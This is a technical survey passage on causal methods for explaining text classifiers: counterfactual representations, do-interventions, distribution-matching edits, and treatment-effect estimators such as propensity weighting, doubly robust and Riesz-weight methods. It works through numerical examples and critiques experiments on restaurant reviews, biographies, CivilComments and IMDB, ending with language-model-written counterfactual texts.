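Under the Gaussian assumption, the average of *x*∥ within each group is an exactly linear function of *x*⊥, so a regression can recover it. Because the noise terms are independent, a praising review gives no information about the noise it would have had as a complaint. That noise has an expected value of zero, so the regression's prediction is the expected counterfactual.

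Restaurant reviews violate the first assumption because good management improves both food and service. Part of the food information ends up in *x*∥, so replacing the service value also changes that information. For average effects, replacement therefore has the same problem as linear erasure. Since *x*⊥ has the same average in every group, replacing praise with complaint using an ordinary least-squares fit gives the praising reviews exactly the same mean vector as the complaining reviews. With a linear head, the estimated average effect in logits is therefore the confounded difference in mean logits between the two groups.

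The fourth assumption matters for individual texts. The first entry of the review at (2, 1) is 0.5 higher than is typical for praising reviews with the same second entry. If this is because the writer is unusually enthusiastic, the counterfactual text should keep that enthusiasm, but the regression discards it. If both concept values shared one noise term, the counterfactual would be (0, 1), with a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.622.

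Lemberger and Saillenfest reject shared noise because it would fix the geometric relation between a vector and its counterfactual, and they see nothing in how texts are produced that justifies this. But independent noise is also hard to justify. In the example, both assumptions imply the same distribution of praising reviews and the same distribution of complaining ones, so distinguishing between the assumptions would require pairs of original and rewritten reviews.

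### Tests on synthetic texts about moods

Lemberger and Saillenfest extended EEEC, the synthetic mood corpus from the CausaLM study, to compare counterfactual representations with those of real counterfactual texts. Each version of their EEEC+ has 40,000 two-sentence texts about a named person. Each text is labelled with one of two genders, one of three racial groups and one of five moods. As in EEEC, changing the name and pronouns produces the counterfactual text.

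The explained model was a logistic regression on vectors from BERT, which was not trained further. In one version of the training data, mood had no correlation with gender or race. In the other, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the rest had the same value for gender or race, such as "female". All the test texts came from the uncorrelated version.

In the table, "distance" is the average total variation distance between the classifier's predictions for the counterfactual representation and for the true counterfactual text. The effects are average total variation distances from the prediction for the original text.

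| Concept | Training data | Same predicted mood | Distance | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Uncorrelated | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Correlated | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Uncorrelated | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Correlated | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

Agreement of 83% is less impressive when compared with a method that leaves every vector unchanged. That method's error equals the true effect, which is the distance between the predictions for the original and counterfactual texts. The counterfactual representations have no lower error than this in the uncorrelated case and slightly higher error in the correlated case. However, they do change the concept itself, since classifiers trained to detect gender or race gave the same answer for them as for the true counterfactuals in 91% to 95% of cases.

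When mood and concept are uncorrelated, the estimated average effects are 8 to 12 times smaller than the reference effects. The gap may come partly from the reference, which averages the sizes of the changes and so includes any change caused by replacing one particular name with another, even if that change has nothing to do with gender. The regression predicts a typical vector for the other gender, which averages out these name-specific changes. Swapping names within the same gender would show how much of the reference effect they explain.

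With correlated training data, the estimates are 24% too high for gender and 10% too high for race. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of bad counterfactual representations causes this. They sorted the texts by how well the two predictions matched. For gender, the correlation between estimated and true individual effects was above 0.75 over the best-matched 66% of texts and above 0.5 over the best-matched 91%. But sorting the texts required the true counterfactuals, so a user without them can't tell which estimates to trust. Confounding could also contribute, because if the regressions were fitted to the correlated texts, changing a man to a woman would also move the vector towards joy.

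### Gender in biographies

Many of the erasure methods were tested on BiasInBios, a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled in 2019. They swapped the gender words in each biography and looked for cases where the swap corrected a wrong prediction. Lemberger and Saillenfest repeated the analysis with counterfactual representations instead of edited texts.

For example, among the biographies of male interior designers that the classifier labeled correctly after the gender change, it had labeled 38.5% "architect" before the change. Among those it labeled correctly after the change for other professions, it had previously predicted "attorney" for 33.3% of male paralegals and "physician" for 10.8% of female surgeons. The analysis recovered eight of the ten profession pairs that De-Arteaga and colleagues had identified.

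The highest rates probably come from small samples. For example, the rates among male interior designers, 38.46% for "architect" and 5.13% for "photographer", match 15 and 2 out of 39 biographies.

Lemberger and Saillenfest acknowledge that the reference texts are also flawed, because swapping gender words leaves other content that is correlated with gender. If a biography mentions a women's college, the college stays when "she" becomes "he". The edited texts therefore measure the effect of explicit gender words, while the counterfactual representations change everything that linearly predicts gender, which can include profession. If most interior designers in the data are women, moving a man's vector towards the women's average also moves it towards interior design. The agreement on eight pairs suggests that the method can identify professions worth investigating, but it doesn't validate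 the size of any effect.

Lemberger and Saillenfest also trained a classifier on the original vectors together with their counterfactuals. The estimated effect of gender fell from 0.088 to 0.003, as expected, because the classifier had been trained to give the same answer before and after that exact edit. But the correlation between a profession's accuracy gap and its share of women fell only from 0.81 to 0.69. A classifier can therefore have an estimated effect near zero and still perform very differently for men and women.

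### The geometric do-intervention

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, take the new concept information from real texts instead of predicting it. Let *P* be an orthogonal projection that removes the concept, which an eraser such as LEACE can supply. For a text with representation *h*, the method keeps *Ph*. It then adds the part that *P* would remove from another text's representation *g*, where that text has the desired concept value *c*. The result is the average of the model's outputs over many such texts:

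$$p(y \mid Ph,\ do(C=c)) = \sum_{g} p\big(y \mid Ph + (I-P)g\big)\; p(g \mid c)$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *y* is the output, which is the next word in a language model or the class in a classifier.

For the review at (2, 1), this means keeping the second entry and taking the first from reviews with complaints about the service. These first entries average −1, so the average logit is 0. If they are spread symmetrically around −1, the average probability is exactly 0.5. The counterfactual representation gives 0.622 because its regression accounts for this review's above-average second entry.

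The do-intervention does not use that information because Guerner and colleagues treat the two parts of the vector as independent. In their causal graph, the preceding words are a confounder because they influence both the concept and the rest of the representation. The intervention removes the arrow from the preceding words to the concept. This also requires assuming that the model determines a concept value before it produces a word and that the preceding words alone determine *Ph*.

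Guerner and colleagues accept that independence probably never holds in practice. They use it to solve a problem with measuring erasure, which they illustrate with a language that has only the word forms "walk" and "goes". "Walk" is always plural and "goes" is always singular, so knowing which verb comes next also reveals its number. Deleting the correct direction for number still leaves 0.88 bits of information about number in the rest of the vector. An eraser judged by that remaining information would also have to delete the verb's identity. Combining the rest of the vector with number information from unrelated sentences breaks the link between verb and number, so the measure no longer penalises the correct direction.

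Guerner and colleagues tested the intervention on whether a language model prefers the singular or plural form of an English verb. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, changing a single direction made the models prefer the requested form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The same intervention failed for the gender of French adjectives in a smaller GPT-2 model, which they attribute to the model's limitations.

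Measurements taken before the intervention had already indicated a difference. The concept direction alone held 52% to 55% of the information about verb number, compared with 34% for French gender. A user can take this measurement before relying on the method. Successfully controlling a verb doesn't show that the method estimates effect sizes correctly, though the method did improve most of the INLP and LEACE scores on the restaurant-review benchmark.

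### Mapping one group onto another

Other methods move every vector from one concept group towards the other group. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that adding the difference between the two groups' averages is the smallest such edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the groups linearly indistinguishable. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) uses MiMiC, which also matches the groups' covariances, so it can stretch and rotate the group as well as shift it. A variant, MiMiC+, pushes the vectors further along the line between the two averages.

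In the two-entry example, both groups have the same covariance, so MiMiC reduces to the simple shift. The table compares the estimates for the review at (2, 1).

| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | Probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove service with LEACE | (0.5, 1) | 0.818 | −0.135 |
| Shift by the difference in averages | (0, 1) | 0.731 | −0.222 |
| Counterfactual representation | (−0.5, 1) | 0.622 | −0.330 |
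| Do-intervention | (−1, 1) on average | 0.500 | −0.453 |

On average across all praising reviews, each of the three replacements lowers the logit by 2, and LEACE lowers it by 1. The replacements give different results for the individual review because they rest on different assumptions about what stays the same when the opinion changes.

Matching the groups' distributions more closely doesn't show which assumption is right. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) explains that a suitable causal model determines a map between groups by pairing outcomes that have the same unobserved influences. Those groups are the ones an intervention on the concept would produce. Because nobody can observe them, *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) uses the observed groups instead. For restaurant reviews, this substitution reintroduces confounding by food, however accurate the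 map is.

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, combines erasure and replacement in one nonlinear method. It learns an invertible map *f*ᵢ for each concept group *i*, and all these maps lead to the same bell-shaped distribution. Applying a text's own map erases the concept. Going back through the map of another group *j* replaces it:

$$x_{j\leftarrow i} = f_j^{-1}\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

A text and its counterfactual therefore have the same erased vector. Infinitely many sets of maps satisfy these conditions, and Saillenfest narrows the choice by favouring simple shifts. The fitting procedure alternates between rotating all the vectors and reshaping each coordinate separately for each group. The first reshaping step lines up the groups' medians, so most of the movement is along the line between the groups' centres.

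Saillenfest tested the method by changing gender in the vectors of 628 short biographies and turning the results back into text with a separate decoder. The first score in the table is the share of gendered words, such as "she" and "his", that match the new gender. BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100, measures how much the wording overlaps with the original biography after the original's gendered words have been swapped.

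| Vector given to the decoder | Gendered words that match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the gender-swapped text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Shift by the difference in averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear map that also matches covariances | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The simple shift leaves more than half of the gendered words unchanged, so an explanation based on it could make a classifier look fair just because the edit was too weak. Saillenfest argues that the two simpler maps get high BLEU scores because they mostly reproduce the original text.

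But MUtE's low BLEU score is also a concern for isolating the effect of gender. The decoder isn't the main cause, because it scores 78.7 on the encodings of the swapped texts. In one example, the man's biography mentions a degree from a college in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. In the woman's version, the college is in South Carolina and the doctorate is from a Pennsylvania university that the original never mentions. If a classifier's predictions differed for these two vectors, part of the difference could come from the universities.

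## Estimating the treatment effect of a word or labelled feature

Treatment-effect estimators compare scores across a collection of ordinary texts instead of editing representations. The treatment *T* is 1 if a text contains a given feature, such as the word "love" in a film review, and 0 otherwise. The covariate *X* is the rest of the text, and the outcome *Y* is a score for the whole text.

The score can come from the classifier being explained or from human annotators. An estimate based on human labels provides a standard for judging the classifier.

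Suppose a collection contains 200 film reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative when judged without the word "love". Of the positive reviews, 80 contain the word and score 0.9, while the other 20 score 0.8. Of the negative reviews, 20 contain the word and score 0.3, while the other 80 score 0.2. The word raises the score by 0.1 in both groups.

### Comparing groups and adjusting for context

Conditional expectation (CONEXP) is the plain subtraction that mixes up food and service in restaurant reviews. It takes the average score of the *n*₁ texts with the feature and subtracts the average score of the *n*₀ texts without it:

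$$\mathrm{CONEXP} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} Y_i$$

In the example this gives 0.78 − 0.32 = 0.46, more than four times the real effect of 0.10. Positive contexts make up 80% of the reviews with the word and 20% of those without it, and a positive context adds 0.6 points. The difference in contexts therefore adds (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36 to the real effect.

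A direct outcome model removes the imbalance by learning a function *g(X, T)* that predicts the score from the context and the word together. It then predicts every text's score with and without the word:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(X_i,1)-g(X_i,0)\big]$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect. If *g* has learned the four scores correctly, the difference is 0.10 for every review. But real reviews don't fall into two kinds of context, so *g* is usually a neural network that takes the whole text as input, and its estimate of the word's effect may include some of the context's effect. A network that ignored the context would return 0.46 again.

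The S-Learner, which Abraham and colleagues adapted to explain classifiers, uses a much simpler outcome model. It fits a logistic regression *E* that predicts the explained model's output from the text's concept labels, such as its opinions of food, service, ambiance and noise. To estimate the effect of better service, it changes the service label from *c* to *c′* and keeps the other labels:

$$\text{S-Learner}(x,\,c\to c') = E(\text{labels of } x \text{ with } C=c') - E(\text{labels of } x \text{ with } C=c)$$

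For a new review, separate classifiers first predict the labels. CONEXP returns the same number for every text, whereas the S-Learner can return a different one for each combination of labels. These individual estimates depend on the form of the regression. A logistic regression fitted to the 200 reviews, with one term for the word and one for the context, gives an effect of 0.078 in positive contexts and 0.122 in negative ones. Both estimates are wrong because the model assumes that the word has a constant effect on the log-odds, but the errors cancel in the average of 0.10.

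The S-Learner can adjust only for labelled concepts. If reviewers who praise the service also write longer reviews, and the classifier's output depends on length, the S-Learner will attribute part of the effect of length to service.

### Weighting by propensity

Inverse-propensity weighting needs no model of the score. It needs the propensity *e(X)* = P(*T* = 1 | *X*), the probability that a text with this context contains the feature. Each text then receives a weight *α*, and the estimate is the average weighted score:

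$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i Y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{T_i}{e(X_i)} - \frac{1-T_i}{1-e(X_i)}$$

The propensity is 0.8 in the positive contexts and 0.2 in the negative ones.

| Context | Contains "love" | Texts | Score | Weight | Texts × score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 80 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 90 |
| Positive | No | 20 | 0.8 | −5 | −80 |
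| Negative | Yes | 20 | 0.3 | 5 | 30 |
| Negative | No | 80 | 0.2 | −1.25 | −20 |

The last column sums to 20, and dividing by 200 gives 0.10. The 20 negative reviews that contain "love" count five times each, so they stand in for all 100 negative contexts. The 80 positive reviews that contain it count 1.25 times each and stand in for all 100 positive contexts. After weighting, the reviews with the word and those without it have the same mix of contexts. (Analysts can also use the propensity to pair similar texts instead of weighting them.)

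### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}_{\text{DR}} = \widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\big(Y_i - g(X_i,T_i)\big)$$

An outcome model that ignores context predicts 0.78 for every review with the word and 0.32 for every other review, so its direct estimate is 0.46. Its predictions are 0.48 too low for positive reviews without the word, which have a weight of −5, and 0.48 too high for negative reviews with it, which have a weight of 5. These two groups contribute −96 to the weighted sum, and the other two contribute +24. The correction is therefore −72/200 = −0.36, which brings the estimate to 0.10.

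The estimate is also correct in the opposite case, when the outcome model *g* is correct but the propensity model is wrong. Every residual is then zero, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. The estimator fails when both models are wrong. For example, with the same poor outcome model and a propensity of 0.5 for every text, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.46.

### Learning the weights directly

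Dividing by an estimated propensity magnifies any error in it. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, avoid the division with a method that Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues had published for general data in 2022. It relies on the Riesz representation theorem, by which there is a single weight function *α*, the Riesz representer, that satisfies

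$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,1)-f(X,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha(X,T)\,f(X,T)]$$

for every function *f* whose square has a finite average. When *f* is the true outcome function, the left side is the average treatment effect and the right side is a weighted average of scores, just as in propensity weighting.

A network can learn these weights without anyone knowing their true values. The aim is to minimise the mean squared difference between the network's weights *a* and the true weights *α*. Expanding the square gives E[*α*²] − 2E[*αa*] + E[*a*²]. The first term doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The theorem, with *a* in the role of *f*, turns the middle term into something computable. What remains is the loss

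$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,a(X,T)^2 - 2\big(a(X,1)-a(X,0)\big)\big]$$

For the positive contexts in the example, *a*₁ is the weight with the word and *a*₀ is the weight without it. The loss is 0.8*a*₁² + 0.2*a*₀² − 2*a*₁ + 2*a*₀, which is lowest at *a*₁ = 1.25 and *a*₀ = −5. The same calculation gives 5 and −1.25 for the negative contexts. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the propensity weights without dividing by a propensity. Training requires running the network on each text both with and without the word, but the edited version needs no score.

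Bansal and Sharma add two small output layers to a shared BERT encoder, one to estimate the weights and one to estimate *g*, and insert both estimates into the doubly robust formula.

### When a context almost never lacks the word

All of these estimators need overlap, which means that every context could occur both with and without the feature, so 0 < *e(X)* < 1. When *e(X)* is close to 0 or 1, the condition is met but helps little. Suppose "love" appears in 99 of 100 positive contexts and in one of 100 negative contexts. The weights are then 1.01 for positive contexts with "love" and −100 for those without it, and 100 for negative contexts with "love" and −1.01 for those without it.

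Now the estimate depends almost entirely on two reviews. If the one positive review without the word scored 0.6 instead of 0.8, the estimated effect would double to 0.20. A small error in the propensity would change the estimate even more. Estimating it as 99.5% instead of 99% in the positive contexts changes that review's weight from −100 to −200, which lowers the estimate from 0.10 to −0.30.

Overlap violations are likely in text because words depend heavily on their surroundings. Bansal and Sharma give the example of "kill", which has almost no chance of appearing in a description of a happy event. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe a more basic problem. An analyst wants to adjust for the whole text because it contains the common causes of the feature and the outcome. But the whole text also determines whether the feature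 is present, so the feature's propensity given the text is always 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch call this an apparent violation and show that a suitably defined effect is still identifiable under weak conditions.

Bansal and Sharma avoid the formal problem by defining *X* as the text without the treated word. This works better for a word than for a concept such as the tone of a complaint, which can't be removed from a sentence. But two long reviews never differ only in the treated word, so the estimate depends on which reviews the encoder represents as having the same context.

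### Tests against known effects

To measure the estimators' errors, Bansal and Sharma altered comments from CivilComments, a collection of online news comments labelled for toxicity. They trained a small classifier to predict which comments were toxic. Then they put "Treated" in front of the comments it classified as toxic and "Untreated" in front of the rest, but swapped the two words in 1%, 5% or 10% of cases to set the overlap. With a chosen probability *τ*, they replaced a comment's toxicity label with the value of the treatment, so the true effect of "Treated" on the label was *τ*.

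These are the errors for estimators built on BERT, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Both doubly robust estimators use the formula above and differ only in how they obtain the weights.

| True effect | Overlap | Direct | Doubly robust, propensity | Doubly robust, Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 1% | 22.1 | 29.0 | 0.6 |
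| 30 | 10% | 4.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

The propensity-based correction made the direct estimate worse in all six rows, while the Riesz weights improved it in all six. The Riesz advantage was less reliable with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. At 1% overlap, the Riesz errors for that model were 16 points for both larger effects, only slightly below the direct model's errors.

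The smallest figures also overstate the accuracy of a single run. Bansal and Sharma call them mean absolute errors, but report the 0.6 with a standard error of 5.3. Three absolute errors that average 0.6 can't have a standard error that large. The 0.6 is more likely the absolute value of the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. An estimator trained once at 1% overlap will probably be off by several points.

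### What the learned weights look like

Bansal and Sharma also estimated the effect of a naturally occurring word, "kill", on toxicity labels. The Riesz weights had the same pattern as in the 200-review example. Comments with "kill" had weights of 1.7 to 1.9 when it appeared among other violent words and about 6.1 when it appeared in less typical surroundings. Comments without "kill" had weights of −3.8 to −4.5 if they were violent and −0.6 to −0.8 if they were not.

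The last pair shows that the network only approximates the exact weights, because the exact weight for a text without the word is −1/(1 − *e*), which is always −1 or lower. In the tests with 1% overlap, exact weights would have produced an average loss of −101, but the lowest validation loss Bansal and Sharma list for that case is −69. The learned weights seem less extreme than the exact ones, which introduces some bias but keeps the estimate from depending on a handful of texts.

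For "kill", the direct model estimated an effect of 18.5 percentage points, the Riesz version 15.8 and the propensity version 36.3. The true effect is unknown. The Riesz estimate is lower than the direct one, which is consistent with the idea that the direct model overestimates the word's effect but doesn't prove it.

Estimated effects on human labels can also point to bias in the annotators. In this data, 58% of comments containing "guys" are labelled toxic, yet the word's estimated effect was 0.1 points. The estimated effects were 14.6 points for "racist", 22.3 for "gay" and 12.9 for "black", although neither of the last two words should make a comment toxic. Bansal and Sharma suggest that the annotators may have been biased. Imperfect adjustment could also contribute, since these words often appear in hostile comments.

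### Training a classifier to match the estimate

Most methods for stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading feature are designed to remove the feature's influence completely. Bansal and Sharma argue that this discards useful information. A rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but it helps when the rest is ambiguous. Their method, feature effect augmentation (FEAG), therefore trains the classifier to give the feature its estimated effect.

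FEAG adds the feature to training texts that lack it, removes it from texts that have it, and labels the new texts so that the average label changes by *τ*. In the 200-review example, if the scores are treated as the probability of a positive label, reviews without "love" are negative 68% of the time. To produce an effect of 0.10, FEAG copies the reviews without "love", adds the word, keeps the positive labels, and changes about 15% (0.10/0.68) of the negative labels to positive.

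Bansal and Sharma tested this on IMDB film reviews that contained a numerical rating. They replaced each high rating with a neutral marker word and deleted each low one. The marker matched the review's sentiment 90% of the time. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the two combinations of rating and sentiment that break this pattern, on the whole test set, and averaged over all four combinations. The average is the accuracy the classifier would have if the four combinations were equally common, so that rating and sentiment were uncorrelated.

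| Training method | Negative review, high rating | Positive review, low rating | Whole test set | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8% | 20.8% | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 15.3% | 43.3% | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| FEAG, effect set to zero | 33.3% | 46.8% | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| INLP | 58.7% | 49.8% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Rating removed from every text | 79.4% | 69.3% | 78.7% | 76.8% |

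FEAG with the estimated effect maintains overall accuracy and improves on both unusual groups, but it still misclassifies most of their reviews. Removing the ratings before training works far better for those groups but lowers accuracy on the whole test set by about ten points. Bansal and Sharma prefer FEAG's compromise, which is reasonable if future reviews resemble the test set, but on these figures removing the ratings is better if the correlation might disappear.

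The gains were smaller elsewhere. For comments with "kill", FEAG raised the four-group average from 65.2% to 66.3%, and removing the word raised it to 66.0%. For the synthetic comments with a true effect of 50 points, FEAG raised the average from 51.0% to 52.4%, while removal raised it to 61.2%.

### When the text omits the confounder

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, tested what happens when something outside the text influences the outcome. They generated 1,000 short word lists, each with three words naming fruits or flowers, three words of praise or criticism, and three words for light or dark film genres. The first two groups of words determined the label. The genre words had no effect on it but tended to match the praise or criticism.

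In a second version, the researchers left the words of praise and criticism out of the text, although the praise or criticism still influenced the label. The table gives the estimated effect of genre, which should be zero. "Match" is the share of texts in which the genre words agree with the praise or criticism, so 50% means no correlation.

| Match | Direct, confounder in text | Riesz, confounder in text | Direct, confounder hidden | Riesz, confounder hidden |
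|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

("Riesz" means something different here. Kumar and colleagues train the weights and *g* together but report only the difference between *g*'s predictions, because the doubly robust correction made their estimates worse on this data.)

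Both methods fail badly when the confounder is hidden, and better weights can't help, because the text contains nothing to adjust for. Hidden confounders are impossible when the outcome is the explained model's score, since the text is the model's only input, and unlikely when annotators label a text they have just read. They are more likely with IMDB's labels, which come from the reviewers' own star ratings and can reflect opinions that the review never states.

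On real tweets, the researchers estimated the effect of the author's race, which they inferred from dialect, on sentiment labels. They expected zero, but both methods estimated 0.27 when race and sentiment agreed in 90% of tweets. This may be partly because they created the correlation by discarding tweets according to the combination of race and label. If the label isn't fully predictable from the wording, race really does help to predict it in the tweets that remain.

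Like FEAG, AutoACER then trains a classifier to match the estimates. It penalizes the classifier when flipping the attribute in the text changes the prediction by more or less than the estimated effect. On the lists with a hidden confounder, AutoACER had the highest average accuracy across the groups where the correlation holds and those where it breaks, and its predictions changed least when the genre changed. On the tweets, a competing method had higher group accuracy but relied on race more than an ordinarily trained classifier did.

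Kumar and colleagues explain this success by proving, for a simple linear classifier, that the estimates only need to rank the attributes correctly. Correct ranking can't explain the result for the hidden confounder, because at a match of 80% or more, genre's estimated effect exceeded 0.35, while that of the fruit and flower words, which did matter, was about 0.3. The classifier still ignored genre, even when the researchers set its target effect to 1.

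The penalty as printed suggests a simpler reason. It subtracts the flipped text's prediction from the original's, regardless of the flip's direction, and compares the difference with the same target *τ*. Texts that have the attribute therefore push the classifier towards an effect of +*τ*, and texts that lack it push towards −*τ*. When the two kinds are equally common, as they are here, the penalty is smallest at an effect of zero, whatever the target. If the experiments used this formula, they show the benefit of suppressing an attribute but provide little evidence about matching an estimate. Bansal and Sharma's version avoids this problem by fixing the direction of the flip.

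### The word "love" in film reviews

In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) adapted Bansal and Sharma's estimator to explain which words matter in IMDB reviews. They added a word such as "asparagus" to a random half of the reviews and flipped labels until the word had a known effect.

| True effect | Estimate, linear sentiment layer | Estimate, multi-layer sentiment network |
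|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.474 | −0.074 |
| −0.25 | −0.274 | −0.055 |
| 0.25 | 0.271 | −0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.465 | 0.030 |

These figures are averages over several settings. The linear version comes close to the true effect, with typical errors of 0.02 to 0.11, while the more flexible network misses the effect almost entirely. When the researchers also trained the encoder, some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. On CivilComments, the unchanged method overestimated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

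Frees and Pollack report errors two to three times smaller than those of Bansal and Sharma at 1% overlap. The comparison isn't fair, because a randomly added word has no confounders. Its propensity is 0.5 in every review, so CONEXP, the same subtraction used to set the known effect, would have recovered that effect almost exactly. The test shows that some versions of the network can fail on an easy problem, but it doesn't show that the others can separate a word from its context.

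Reviews that contain "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but Frees and Pollack estimate that the word itself adds only 2.9 points. A small effect is plausible given the reviews they sampled. One positive review uses the word only to describe a character who falls in love, and the writer of one negative review loved "the original Boogeyman". The estimate ranges from 2.3 to 3.4 points depending on one training setting, but this range isn't a margin of error for the effect. The classifier reached 87.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set, and the study doesn't report accuracy on groups where the correlation doesn't hold.

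### Why not delete the word and rerun the classifier?

To measure how the explained model responds to "love", we can delete the word from each review, run the model again and average the changes in its score. Nothing else in the text changes, so context can't confound the result. The estimators agree with this test when they estimate the same effect. If *Y* is the explained model's own score, the perfect outcome model *g* is the explained model itself, and all the residuals are zero. The doubly robust estimate is then the average difference between the model's scores with and without the word.

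The estimators are useful because deleting a word doesn't show whether the classifier's response to it is justified. Suppose the scores in the 200-review example are human labels, and deleting "love" lowers a classifier's score by 0.30 on average. The effect estimated from the labels is only 0.10, so the remaining 0.20 suggests that the classifier uses the word as a proxy for a positive context.

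Bansal and Sharma's results include this comparison, because their direct estimate is a deletion test on a classifier trained on the labels. For the IMDB ratings, the classifier's response was 72 points, while the Riesz estimate of the effect on the labels was 53. In the synthetic comments with 1% overlap, the classifier's response differed by 20 points from the true effect of 50.

A gap between the classifier's change in prediction and the estimated effect is a reason to suspect the classifier, but the estimate may be wrong instead. A small gap doesn't show that the classifier is right, either. In the word lists with a hidden confounder, a classifier that changed its prediction by 0.58 in response to genre would have matched the Riesz estimate exactly, even though genre had no effect.

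Deletion can also create texts that nobody would write. Taking the verb out of "I love this film" leaves "I this film", and the broken grammar may affect the classifier's score. The direct and Riesz estimators can have the same problem, since both use a network's outputs on edited texts. Frees and Pollack put "love" in front of reviews that lack it and mask it in reviews that have it, so their estimate partly describes reviews that begin with a stray word. CONEXP and propensity weighting use only scores of real texts, but when overlap is poor, few of those texts are relevant.

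## Comparing a text with a rewritten or matched counterpart

An analyst can delete a word such as "love" from a review, but a concept such as service has no single word to delete. A more general way to measure how the explained model responds to a concept is to run it on a second complete text that differs in that concept:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x,\,c\to c') = f(\tilde x_{c'}) - f(x)$$

Here *x̃* stands in for the counterfactual text. A language model can write *x̃*, or a search can find it among real texts. The classifier stays unchanged, and the same pair of texts can help explain any number of classifiers.

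### Asking a language model for the counterfactual

A prompt for a counterfactual must specify which concept to change, called the treated concept, and which concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues use the causal graph to choose the fixed concepts, which must satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. None of them can be an effect of the treated concept, and together they must block every path that leads from the treated concept back through its causes to the prediction. When service is the treated concept in the restaurant graph, food, ambiance and noise meet this criterion.

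For the lobster review, the prompt could be "Change the opinion of the service from negative to positive. Keep the praise for the food and decor, and don't mention noise." A good answer is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The prompt should not include an instruction to keep the review at four stars, because the diner's rating depends partly on the service, and the language model could add a new complaint to offset the friendly waiter.

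Gat and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, first with instructions alone and then with three human-written edits per concept as examples, so twelve edits cover all four restaurant concepts. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews. T5 gave the estimates closest to the reference effects, which also came from human edits.

A rewrite can change more than the prompt specifies. In a separate dataset of tweets, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite a tweet by a teenage girl with no stated job to make her a farmer. GPT-4 placed her "out in the fields", but it also replaced "OMG, like" with "Gosh", which makes her sound less like a teenager. If a classifier's prediction changed, part of the change could be due to her apparent age.

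Concept classifiers can catch some of these errors. When Gat and colleagues generated counterfactuals as training data, they discarded those in which a concept that should have stayed fixed appeared to change. This filter misses changes in length or style, which have no labels. A useful control is to request a rewrite that changes no concept and measure how much the prediction changes.

### When another concept should change too

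Suppose slow service can make the food worse, and a review reads "We waited an hour and the lobster arrived cold." If the prompt improves the service but keeps the opinion of the food the same, the result is "The waiter was quick, but the lobster arrived cold." This text is right for estimating the direct effect of service, but for the total effect the rewrite should usually have the lobster arrive hot, because better service can also improve the food.

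Suppose the classifier predicts 1.5 stars for the original review, 2.5 for a version with quick service and cold lobster, and 4.5 for one with quick service and hot lobster. If quick service would have kept the lobster hot in 80% of such cases, the expected prediction is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.1 stars, so the total effect is 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6 stars. Holding the food constant, with the lobster still cold, gives an effect of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 star.

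Allowing a language model to change the mediator doesn't ensure that it does so as often as it should. Gat and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the example of the patient with a cough, telling it that a milder cough could affect the sore throat. In one rewrite the throat was clearly better, and in another it had barely changed. If a language model kept the lobster hot in only half of its rewrites, the estimated effect in the restaurant example would be 2 stars. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the rewrites so that those with hot lobster count for 80% of the average. The causal graph doesn't provide this percentage, so it has to be estimated.

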